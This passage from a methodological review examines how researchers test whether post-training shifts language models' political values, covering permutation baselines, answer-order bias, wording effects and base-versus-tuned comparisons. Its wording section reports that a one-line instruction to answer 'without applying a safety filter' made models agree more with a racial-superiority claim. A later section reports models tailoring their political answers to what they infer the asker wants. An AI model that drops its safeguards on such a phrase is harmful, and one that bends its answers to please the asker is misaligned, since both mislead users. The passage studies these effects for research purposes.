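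The rule that all wordings of a question flip together has the same purpose. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) concludes that flipping whole clusters seems to be the only option when exchangeability is implausible. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents configure software environments, flips whole families of related tasks. Its 14 families give 2¹⁴, or 16,384, sign patterns, few enough to try them all. In the comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 patterns were at least as extreme as the data, for a p-value of 0.0015. In the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 were, for a p-value of 0.59.

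### Preferences unrelated to the claimed trait

Forced-choice studies need another kind of baseline, because a model may choose consistently for reasons unrelated to the claimed trait. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. They tested whether 29 features, such as the size of a number or the share of vowels in a name, predicted the choices. For each kind of item, they gave each model 200 pairs in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 choices.

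If the model chose by coin flip, an item with a given feature would win between 49.3% and 50.7% of 20,000 choices in 95% of studies, so a win rate of 51% would be significant. But a model with stable preferences tends to make the same choice each time it sees a pair, and the 20,000 choices cover only 200 pairs. Blumer and colleagues therefore simulated 25,000 models with perfectly stable but arbitrary preferences. For each one, they ranked the items at random, used the ranking to decide every pair, and recorded how often the item favoured by each feature won.

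For a feature on which no pair is tied, 95% of unrelated rankings should give a win rate between about 42% and 58%. (The variance is slightly larger than for 200 independent pairs, because each item appears in two pairs.) The real models chose the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons, and the name more common among babies born in 2020 in 65% to 75%. An unrelated ranking would almost never produce these results, but it could easily produce the 48% to 56% win rates for longer names.

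The paper's main results table also shows three of the random rankings next to the models, and six of the random rankings' roughly 80 win rates are starred as statistically significant. According to the caption, the stars reflect a Bonferroni correction for 183 tests. However, one starred win rate is 58%, which has a p-value of about 0.02 for at most 200 pairs, far above the corrected threshold of 0.0003. The stars therefore seem to be uncorrected, in which case chance alone would produce about four among the random rankings' win rates.

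This null is strict enough to show that the choices are related to a feature, but not that the models choose because of it. Large numbers tend to have large digit sums, for example, and models also favoured numbers with larger digit sums. To separate such features, Blumer and colleagues made new pairs that differed in one feature and were as similar as possible in the others. Multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of the original comparisons, but in the new pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 points. Models can therefore strongly prefer a feature even when its win rate is inside the null range, because other features offset the preference. Fitting a regression on all the features at once to the original choices worked better, predicting the win rates in the new pairs with an average error of 5 points for numbers and 8 for names.

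A study of post-training would have to simulate a ranking for each checkpoint. With 200 pairs, the win rates of two unrelated rankings can differ by up to 11 points before the difference is significant at 0.05. So if a model chose the more egalitarian of two outcomes in 50% of pairs before post-training and 60% afterwards, it might have reordered its preferences for reasons unrelated to equality. This baseline is probably too strict for most fine-tuning, which leaves much of the earlier ranking in place. A researcher could instead shuffle only as much of the ranking as post-training changed.

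### Matching a model's answers to people's

Some studies claim that a model's answers have the same structure as people's. They often use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that explain why answers to different questions go together. Each question has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the two are related. Tucker's φ measures how similar a model's loadings are to the human ones:

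φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the human and model loadings of question i. Suppose four questions have human loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 and model loadings of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The question with the highest human loading has the lowest model loading, and the two sets of loadings have a correlation of −1. Yet φ is 0.89, because all the loadings are positive. Some researchers would take a value above 0.85 as a sign that the structure is the same.

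Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how high φ gets by chance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had each model answer four workplace questionnaires as those people. They compared the resulting loadings with those of 263 real employees, then shuffled the question labels on the model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ each time. The shuffling also accounts for a bias in the method, which finds some similarity even in random data because it searches for the best match between the model's factors and the human ones.

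| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

The work engagement questionnaire had the highest φ, but the evidence is much stronger for work performance. Of the 37 models, 30 had a usable factor solution for work performance, and all 30 passed the test. For work engagement, ten models were within the range expected by chance, including one with a φ of 0.856. MiniMax M3, which ranked first on the paper's overall measure of similarity to people, had a p-value of 0.94 for engagement with change.

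These counts are not corrected for the 148 combinations of model and questionnaire. A Bonferroni correction would leave no result significant, because the threshold would be 0.0003 and 500 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.002. Still, chance would produce only about two significant models per questionnaire, so most of the 16 to 30 are probably real.

The shuffle is far stricter than a fixed cutoff, but it mixes questions from all parts of a questionnaire. Questions on the same subscale often have similar wording, so a model that only groups similarly worded questions could do better than the shuffled data without reproducing finer patterns in people's answers. Shuffling only within subscales would test for those patterns. *UtilityBench* (2026) uses a similar restriction to check whether language models and people agree on how serious the consequences of an error would be. It shuffles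 the models' scores only among records with the same source and answerability class. None of 9,999 such shuffles gave a correlation as high as the real one, so broad differences between these groups don't fully explain the agreement.

### Testing for identical distributions

Other studies measure how far a model's distribution of answers is from a human group's. Such distances have no obvious threshold for "far", so Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) replace them with a permutation test in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 498 contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of a given demographic group. For each question, they pooled its answers with those of real members of the group, randomly relabeled the answers "human" or "model", and compared the real difference with the differences after shuffling.

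The model's answers differed significantly from every group's on at least 75% of questions, when chance would account for about 5%. On the questions that divided people most, the model differed significantly from nearly every group, compared with about 35% of groups on the questions that divided people least. A second test, which uses theoretical critical values instead of shuffling, gave similar results.

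Each test covers a single question, so shuffling individual answers is legitimate here. But the null hypothesis, that the two distributions are identical, is too easy to reject. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will differ from any group whose members disagree, whichever answer it gives. That alone would produce the pattern Hong and colleagues found on divided questions. A tendency to pick certain letters would also cause rejections. The results show convincingly that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor stand-in for these groups, but not that it held different opinions from them.

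The share of rejected questions is also a poor measure of a value shift. It grows with the number of answers collected, and it could be close to 100% before and after post-training even if the model had moved much closer to the human answers. A better method would be to compute each checkpoint's distance from the human answers on every question and apply a sign-flip test to the changes in distance.

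### How much scores drift between releases

Some studies report the average size of a change regardless of its direction. That average is above zero even when nothing has changed, because random errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how large the average would be when nothing has changed. They tested three successive generations of each of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using 200 items from each test and three prompt templates. Across the 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations, the score changed by an average of 8.00 points up or down.

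For their baseline, they assumed that all three generations of a family had the same probability of a correct answer on a given test and template, equal to the average of the three. They then simulated each score as 200 independent draws with that probability, averaged over the templates and calculated the 40 changes. In 5,000 simulations, the average change was 2.22 points, and it was below 3.30 in 99.9% of them. A quick calculation gives about the same average change. A score near 50% on 200 items has a standard error of 3.5 points. Averaging three independent templates reduces it to 2.0, and taking the difference between two generations raises it to 2.9. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard deviation, which here is 2.3 points.

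The observed drift is 3.6 times the baseline, and no single test or model family accounts for it. When Fan and colleagues left out one test or one family at a time, the drift stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points. It was 8.9 points when they counted unreadable answers as wrong, and 7.7 when they kept only the five transitions in which the models stayed the same size. Of the changes, 47.5% were declines. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by an average of 3.1 points per generation. The ranking of the four families was no more stable than a random reordering, although four families are too few to support much of a conclusion.

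Fan and colleagues call their baseline a reference and do not report a p-value from it, because it wrongly assumes independence, which causes errors in opposite directions. All the models answered the same items, which makes the real noise in a comparison smaller than the simulated noise. But the three templates also share those items, so averaging over the templates removes less noise than the simulation assumes. The researchers could not run a paired test because they had saved only total scores. Each middle generation also appears in two comparisons, so the 40 changes are not independent.

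These problems are unlikely to explain the result. Even if the three templates were fully redundant, the baseline would grow only by a factor of √3, to 3.8 points, which is still less than half the observed drift. The null is also much stricter than measuring the same model twice, which would have shown almost no change because the models always gave their most likely answer. It is therefore strict enough to support the paper's conclusion that a score from one release should not be carried over to the next.

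This baseline is not strict enough to show that post-training changed the models' values, and Fan and colleagues do not claim that it did. Successive generations also differ in their pretraining data, and some differ in size or tokenizer. The baseline also counts any change in answering habits as drift. Between the second and third generations of Qwen, the score on TruthfulQA fell from 51% to 25%, and the score on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, fell from 65% to 43%. The other three scores fell by less than five points. The newer model may have become less truthful and more biased, or it may have handled those two multiple-choice formats differently. A baseline built from total scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

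## Answer order, format and wording: tests on models that have not changed

If researchers change only how they ask a question and the model's score changes, training cannot be the cause. These tests show how large a value shift must be before a change in answering habits stops being a good explanation for it.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to ask about matters such as sex, income and health insurance. As in OpinionQA, the researchers recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option letter.

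How evenly people's answers split varies a lot between these questions. Respondents divide almost equally on sex, but most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year. Each base model, however, spread its probability across the answer options about equally widely on every question, and larger models spread it more widely than smaller ones. The researchers suspected that the models were responding to something other than the questions' content.

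### A-bias and order averaging

To find out, they presented the answers in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. (They tried at most 5,000 orders for long lists of answers, and 50 for OpenAI's models.) Over all the orders, each answer appears next to each letter equally often, so a model that responds only to content will choose every letter equally often. The researchers define A-bias as the departure from this:

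A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and the probability is averaged over the orders. On a two-option question, A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to 0.5 for one that always does. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. The bias persisted when "A" was no longer listed first, so the letter matters as well as the position.

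After averaging over answer orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. Most of the differences between base models had come from option bias.

Instruction-tuned models' averaged answers varied more from question to question than base models' did, so the content of the questions had some influence. But their answers were consistently closer to the census than base models' answers only among the larger models. GPT-4 came closest, and even its answers were nearer to uniform than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

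A language model has no sex or income, so an even spread of answers to a census question isn't very surprising. Opinion questions are a better test, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 1,500 opinion questions from US surveys and 2,300 from international ones. The models again seemed to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Suppose that 55% of one group and 80% of another support a policy. A model that answers at random supports it 50% of the time, which is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, so it seems to represent the first group better, although it has no opinion. In the US data, the groups with the most evenly spread answers include people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models matched these groups best.

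Santurkar and colleagues reported a shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups after training on human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could also be an artefact of option bias, but they do not demonstrate it. The newest models they tested are from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 generation, which is now old.

Chetvergov and colleagues' 2026 results on A choices show that option bias persists. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order on Phi-3-mini, a small post-trained model. They asked it 193 questions from the World Values Survey, drew 500 answers to each, and reversed the answer scale for a random half of the draws. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answers under the two orders differed by about 0.20. The model chose options more often when they came later in the list, which is the opposite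 of a preference for A. A correction estimated on one model can therefore make another model's results worse.

### How answer order can reverse a value shift

Suppose a base model picks "A" 70% of the time, whatever A stands for. After post-training, it picks "agree" 60% of the time in either order. The measured shift depends on where "agree" appears:

| Position of "agree" | Support before | Support after | Apparent shift |
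|---|---|---|---|
| First (A) | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Second (B) | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Average of both orders | 50% | 60% | +10 points |

A study that lists "agree" first would report that post-training reduced support, and one that lists it second would report a large increase. Adding questions would not correct either result.

With two options, measured support is s + b when "agree" comes first and s − b when it comes second, where s is the order-averaged support and b is the A-bias. The apparent shift is Δs + Δb or Δs − Δb, so a study that uses only one order misstates the shift by the size of the change in b. In the example, s rises by 10 points and b falls by 20, so the error is 20 points. If the trained model had kept its 20-point bias, both orders would have shown the correct 10-point increase.

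The bias may not stay the same after post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found A-bias of similar strength in base and instruction-tuned models, which is mildly reassuring, but they compared two groups of models, and the bias can still change a good deal in any one model. Williams and colleagues also tested ten versions of Phi-3-mini that other researchers had fine-tuned on posts from different Reddit communities. The order effect ranged from 0.13 to 0.30 across these versions. When they instead told the original model to answer as a member of each community, the range was only 0.17 to 0.23.

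Reversing the order of the answer options flipped the ranking of two of the fine-tuned versions. In the original order, the version trained on a Middle Eastern forum had an average answer of 0.52 and the one trained on a liberal forum had 0.46. In the reversed order, the averages were 0.25 and 0.32. Averaged over both orders, the two versions are almost identical. These averages combine questions on unrelated subjects, so they don't measure any particular value, but the same reversal could happen on a questionnaire that does.

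Post-training also changes how models react to other features of a question. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of original and altered survey questions. Some alterations, such as opening with "Wouldn't you agree that...", are known to sway people, while others, such as typos, are known not to. The Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained on human feedback, generally reacted less than their base models to the alterations that sway people, particularly changes of wording, although removing the middle option from a scale generally affected the chat models more. The chat models also reacted more to typos and scrambled letters. In the 29 settings where both a base model and its chat version changed significantly, the chat version changed more in 23, and its effect was 81% larger on average. A flaw in a question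 may therefore affect one checkpoint more than the other.

### What order averaging cannot fix

In the worked example, the base model favours one answer letter whatever the question, so averaging over answer orders gives it 50% support. A model that answered based on the content of each question and supported half of the policies would get the same score. The ten-point rise is a real change in the answers, but "support rose from 50% to 60%" wrongly implies that the base model had a position on the policies.

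*Navigating the digital spectrum* gave eight post-trained Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test in four arrangements, reversing the answers, the answer keys, both or neither. Any model that chooses only by key or position then lands at the exact centre of the compass. To distinguish such models from moderate ones, the paper counts how often a model's most likely answer points in the left-libertarian direction, which would happen half the time by chance. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 0.50 on both axes, so its position near the centre reflects answers unrelated to the propositions. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.71 on the economic axis and 0.70 on the social one. A base model that appears to move from the centre to the left during post-training may therefore only have started to answer the questions.

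Order averaging also does not remove a model's preference for particular words. A model that answers "strongly disagree" to every proposition scores zero on the economic axis, because agreeing moves the score left on nine propositions and right on nine. On the social axis, agreeing moves the score one way on 31 propositions and the other way on 12, so the model ends up 4.36 points from the centre. Averaging over both orders cancels that score if the model chose "strongly disagree" because it came first, but not if it chose the words themselves.

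The direction of this error is disputed. *Navigating the digital spectrum* places a model that always disagrees on the authoritarian side. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the propositions by hand and found that agreement is the right-wing answer on 25 social propositions and the left-wing answer on 10. Their count would place a model that always disagrees on the libertarian side. Across the whole test, they count 36 right-wing and 20 left-wing propositions, so a respondent who answers "agree" to all 62 would score 16/62, or 0.26 points to the right, on their scale from −2 to +2. If post-training makes a model more agreeable, that alone should move it right on this measure. The leftward lean that many studies report is therefore hard to explain by a habit of agreeing.

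A test can control for a habit of agreeing by reversing the statements as well as the answers. Ceron, Falk and colleagues did this in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), using 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For each statement they wrote paraphrases, a version with "not" added, and a version with the opposite meaning. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for perfect reversal. On paraphrases, Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 and a group of six students scored 0.90. On negated statements, where a consistent respondent should switch sides, the students scored −0.69 and the model only −0.36. With paraphrases alone, the model would have looked about as consistent as the students.

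Option bias can still distort claims that post-training made a model more moderate or more extreme, even after answers are averaged over a graded scale and its reverse. A model that always picks the first of four options answers "strongly disagree" in one order and "strongly agree" in the other. One that always picks the second answers "disagree" and then "agree". Both average out to the centre, but the first seems to hold strong opinions and the second mild ones. Averaging over all 24 orders would remove the bias, but most of them would scramble the scale, and the question would no longer look like a normal survey question.

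### Reversed scales and differences between countries

Whether a format effect is large enough to matter depends on the size of the differences a study wants to detect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used differences between countries as their yardstick. They selected 180 questions with four-point answer scales from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and kept only questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found a standard deviation between countries of 0.114.

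They then put the questions to five large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one variation they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In another they asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. They set the temperature to zero and averaged three runs. Every model's answers changed significantly, often by more than 0.114, the typical distance between a country and the international average.

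The true effect may be larger than this comparison suggests, because the paper's formula multiplies each condition's average by that condition's share of the answers before subtracting. With two conditions of equal size, this halves the difference, so the 0.20 gap that Williams and colleagues found would count as only 0.10.

On the other hand, this yardstick makes instability easier to claim, because most disagreement about values is within countries, and country averages differ much less than individual people do. The models may also have misread the reversed scale, on which 4 means "not at all", if they associate high numbers with "more". Such a misreading would not be evidence of an unstable opinion, but it would distort a comparison between models and countries just as much.

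Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they did not ask about values directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 job application letters in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. There were six cultural dimensions. Telling the model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed the preferences on three of them. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had a significant effect on five, but these effects were small, at most 0.09. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach changed three dimensions by between 0.29 and 0.37 on the same measure. (They also repeated a well-known forced-choice experiment with a neutral option added.)

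### Wording and question order

The best-known demonstration that wording matters dates from January 2024, when Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model the Political Compass Test with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on..." and "What is your view on...". When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the propositions, its economic and social coordinates were −1.5 and −1.9. When they told it to "state" its opinion, they were −3.2 and −4.4. Mistral's position moved by a similar distance, about three points. Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 positions on the test's website. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14.

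Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. The result undermines precise coordinates, and any claim based on one wording that post-training moved a model by a point or two, but not the finding that both models lean left-libertarian.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a newer, more systematic version of this experiment. It varies language, instructions, introductory text, answer keys and other features together, in 300 combinations for each model and level of numerical precision, and uses an analysis of variance to estimate how much each feature contributes. Language was among the most influential, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. This is closer to the earlier result than it looks, because the three-point gaps are between the two most distant of ten positions, and gaps that wide would be normal if wording had a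 standard deviation of slightly less than one point on each axis. In all seven models larger than 1B, language, instructions, introductory text and answer order had significant effects on both axes. Reducing the precision of the model's parameters had the weakest effect.

Some single sentences had much larger effects. When models wrote an answer in their own words before choosing an option, telling them to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved all 12 model variants in the authoritarian direction, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. On a four-category scale, agreement with a proposition about racial superiority rose by 1.3 categories on average. The models had become more willing to agree with whatever the proposition asserted.

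The study also found that as the temperature fell, the models' answers became less random, but the total variation in the coordinates of the four largest models stayed about the same because small changes to the prompt had larger effects. At temperature zero, a slight rewording can switch a nearly undecided model from one answer to the other. A researcher who repeats one prompt at temperature zero would see the same answer every time and could easily mistake it for a stable position.

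When a model answers several questions in one conversation, their order affects its answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), collected more than two million responses to personality questionnaires from 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. Reordering the questions alone caused large shifts, and rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models did not make the responses noticeably more stable. Even among models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation was above 0.3 on a five-point scale. If two checkpoints each had an independent error of that size, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.42, and only a shift of more than 0.8 points would stand out from the error. Giving both checkpoints the same questions in the same order should remove part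 of this error.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

A survey prompt also contains clues about the person who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether these clues affect models' political scores. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, and collected 30,990 responses. When the prompt had no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three tests. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide the US parties.

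The researchers then added one sentence before the same questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed to the right of centre. When the person asking was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the distributions of answers.

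Random variation in the answers doesn't explain this. The researchers repeated the main conditions three more times. Even in the most variable condition, the standard deviation between repetitions was about a fifth of the average shift. All six models showed the same asymmetry. A sign-flip test that treats each model as one observation gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03, the lowest possible with six models.

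Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models by default treat the asker as someone who expects a left-wing answer, so their answers have little room to move further left. To test this, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for an openly progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses.

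These replies are suggestive, but a model's account of its own answers can be wrong. A model that leans left for other reasons might also assume that other people want left-wing answers. The models could also have read the introductory sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Against this, Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right (r = 0.80), whereas such a cue should not easily shift a firmly held position. That argument is weak because a correlation of 0.80 across six models has a p-value of about 0.06, and some correlation is built in. The shift is measured from the baseline, so if the cue brought all the models to the same place, those that started further left would have to move further.

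A smaller experiment in the same paper limits how much of the left lean the presumed asker can explain. On 30 highly partisan questions, the researchers introduced the asker as a student doing homework, an ordinary American or a retiree. The student made almost no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. The models therefore still leaned left by nearly as much as before with all three of these ordinary askers.

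The problem is larger for claims about training, because post-training rewards answers that people like and may make a model better at predicting what its questioner wants. If so, its answers to a survey that seems to come from an academic would shift to the left, even if the model had only become more accommodating. Törnberg and Schimmel tested only finished assistants, so the size of this effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by questioning the model before and after post-training, with the questioner stating a different identity each time.

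### Real dependence on context, and the effect of size

One could reply that much of this variation isn't noise. People also adjust their answers to the interviewer, and survey researchers don't conclude from this that people have no opinions. A model that gives conservatives and progressives different answers will also do so in real conversations, so an average over all askers would hide a difference that matters to its users.

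Some evidence supports this reply. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured several systems' personality scores five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation. The scores changed when the researchers placed the systems in particular locations or described particular events. These changes were limited for single models but large for AutoGen, a system in which several model-driven agents work together. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters in long conversations. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the models' self-descriptions changed by 0.2 points or less on average. Observers' ratings of the models' behaviour were less stable, falling by up to 4 points for the most pronounced characters.

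These results are compatible with the instability that Tosato and colleagues found, because a measurement can be repeatable under the same conditions and still change when the conditions do. A-bias, for example, is perfectly repeatable, but it can make a model choose a different answer when the options are reordered. A change in the answer counts as an error if the change in context gives no reason to answer differently. The letter next to an answer gives no such reason, but the identity of the person asking might, at least for a model that is supposed to adapt to its users. Wording is somewhere in between, because few paraphrases have exactly the same meaning.

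If context affects a model's answers, a single number can't describe how post-training changed them, which makes claims about the change harder to establish. For example, post-training might raise the share of a model's answers that are closer to those of Democrats from 60% to 75% when the asker is unidentified, and lower it from 45% to 30% when the asker is conservative. A study with the usual prompt, which doesn't identify the asker, would report a move to the left, but it would be more accurate to say that the model now adapts more to the person asking.

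Larger models might be more consistent, in which case many of these problems would fade as models improve. The evidence is good for option bias. Small models had the strongest A-bias in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Ceron and colleagues found that reliability generally rose with size. When they sampled 30 answers to each prompt, Llama 2 70B took a clear side on more than 80% of statements, compared with about 40% for the least reliable models. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the larger models' answers followed the content of the propositions more closely.

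For other kinds of sensitivity, size has helped less. Tjuatja and colleagues found no steady trend across the three sizes of Llama 2. The models that Khan and colleagues tested were among the largest of their time, as were those that changed sides for a conservative asker. Tosato and colleagues found only limited gains in stability from size, and found that reasoning before answering could increase the variation. The reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models had the opposite effect on political coordinates, roughly halving their spread on the social axis at the median. But it also moved the models 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis, so the steadier measurements were not simply more precise measurements of the same position. (The two modes used different sampling settings as well, which may account for part of the difference.)

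For a study of post-training, a difference between the two checkpoints in how consistently they answer may matter more than the size of the model. Ceron and colleagues also tested base models, and none gave reliable answers, so they concluded that they could not investigate whether training on human feedback had affected the political leanings they found in the finished assistants.

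## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Other researchers have made the comparison that Ceron and colleagues could not, by asking the same questions of a base model and the assistant its developer made from it, both already public. This requires no training and tests assistants that people use. But the researchers can't control what the developer did between the two checkpoints, and the comparison still depends on the base model's answers even when it can't answer properly.

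### OpinionQA

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback moved models toward liberal views, based on an alignment score. For each question, they calculated how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's distribution of answers into a group's. They divided this distance by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

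OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 for closeness to liberals and 0.773 for closeness to conservatives. Its tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. The tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but further from both groups than the base model was. One reason is that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while few groups of people agree that strongly.

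Subtracting the conservative score from the liberal one gives a rough measure of each model's lean:

| Base model | Tuned model | Lean before | Lean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | text-ada-001 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| davinci | text-davinci-001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| j1-grande | j1-grande-v2-beta | −0.014 | 0.008 |
| davinci | text-davinci-003 | 0.001 | 0.038 |

The largest change is in the last row, which isn't a true before-and-after pair. OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which it had built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. The other three pairs seem to match, and all three moved toward liberals, but by at most 0.022, and the table of scores has no standard errors.

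Santurkar and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the format by repeating the analysis with the answers to each question in a random order, and by trying two other prompt templates on 500 contentious questions. The scores changed slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched best stayed largely the same. Over some 1,500 questions, shuffling breaks the link between an answer's letter and its political leaning, so a preference for "A" could not have produced the liberal lean.

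But shuffling doesn't resolve the objection from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that a base model answering at random seems to resemble the groups whose members are most divided. There is therefore better evidence for the tuned models' lean than for the base models' starting point.

### Hidden Persuaders

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions during the 2024 US presidential campaign by having each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All three tuned models chose Biden every time, while the base versions of Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8×7B and Qwen1.5-72B chose him 85, 47 and 100 times. The researchers swapped the order of the names in half the runs, and all 15 of the Llama base model's votes for Trump came when Trump was listed first. Because the vote is a single question, repeating it doesn't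 measure how the models would answer other questions.

Their open-ended test covers more ground. They asked about the policies of each candidate on 45 topics, in neutral terms and then about positive and negative effects, and collected ten answers to each question. A dictionary-based program scored how positive each answer sounded, after the researchers had masked the candidates' names. The gap in favour of Biden was larger in the tuned models for all three kinds of question:

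| Question about policies | Gap, base models | Gap, tuned models | Size of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 | 3.1 |
| Positive effects | 0.070 | 0.159 | 5.6 |
| Negative effects | 0.012 | 0.117 | 5.9 |

These paired t-tests probably used either the 135 combinations of topic and model or the 1,350 separate answers as their units. For the neutral questions, t is 3.109 and the reported p-value is 0.002, which is consistent with either number of units. Using the 45 topics would have given a p-value of 0.003.

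Both choices of unit treat related data as independent. If the units were combinations of topic and model, and the three models' shifts on each topic were perfectly correlated, the t-values would fall by a factor of √3, to 1.8, 3.2 and 3.4, and the result for neutral questions would no longer be significant. If the units were separate answers, the correction could be larger. A sign-flip test on the three pairs of models can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the reported tests are evidence about these three pairs and not about instruction tuning in general.

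Part of the gap may also have a less political explanation. A base model that wanders off the question will sound about equally positive whichever candidate the question names, which pulls its gap toward zero. Across all 18 tuned models that Potter and colleagues tested, the refusal rate was 35.6% for questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies and 16.9% for those about Trump's. A polite refusal sounds less negative than a list of failures, so if the averages included refusals, some of the last row's gap reflects a difference in willingness to criticise. That difference is politically relevant, but it is not the same as a difference in opinion.

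### A shift that survives reversing the answers

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, made a better-controlled comparison. They took policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and told each model to pretend to be a voter and answer "Support" or "Oppose". They asked every question five times in each answer order and kept the most common answer. They placed the models on the single dimension that best captures differences among the human respondents' answers. In 2022, self-described Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on this scale and Strong Republicans about +4.2.

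The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored within about a point of voters who lean toward neither party. The Llama 3.1 70B base model did too in 2024, but its 2022 score was −1.73, between Weak and Strong Democrats. All three instruction-tuned versions scored near the Strong Democrats in both years.

| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 | Conservative answers before, 2022 | Conservative answers after, 2022 |
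|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 |

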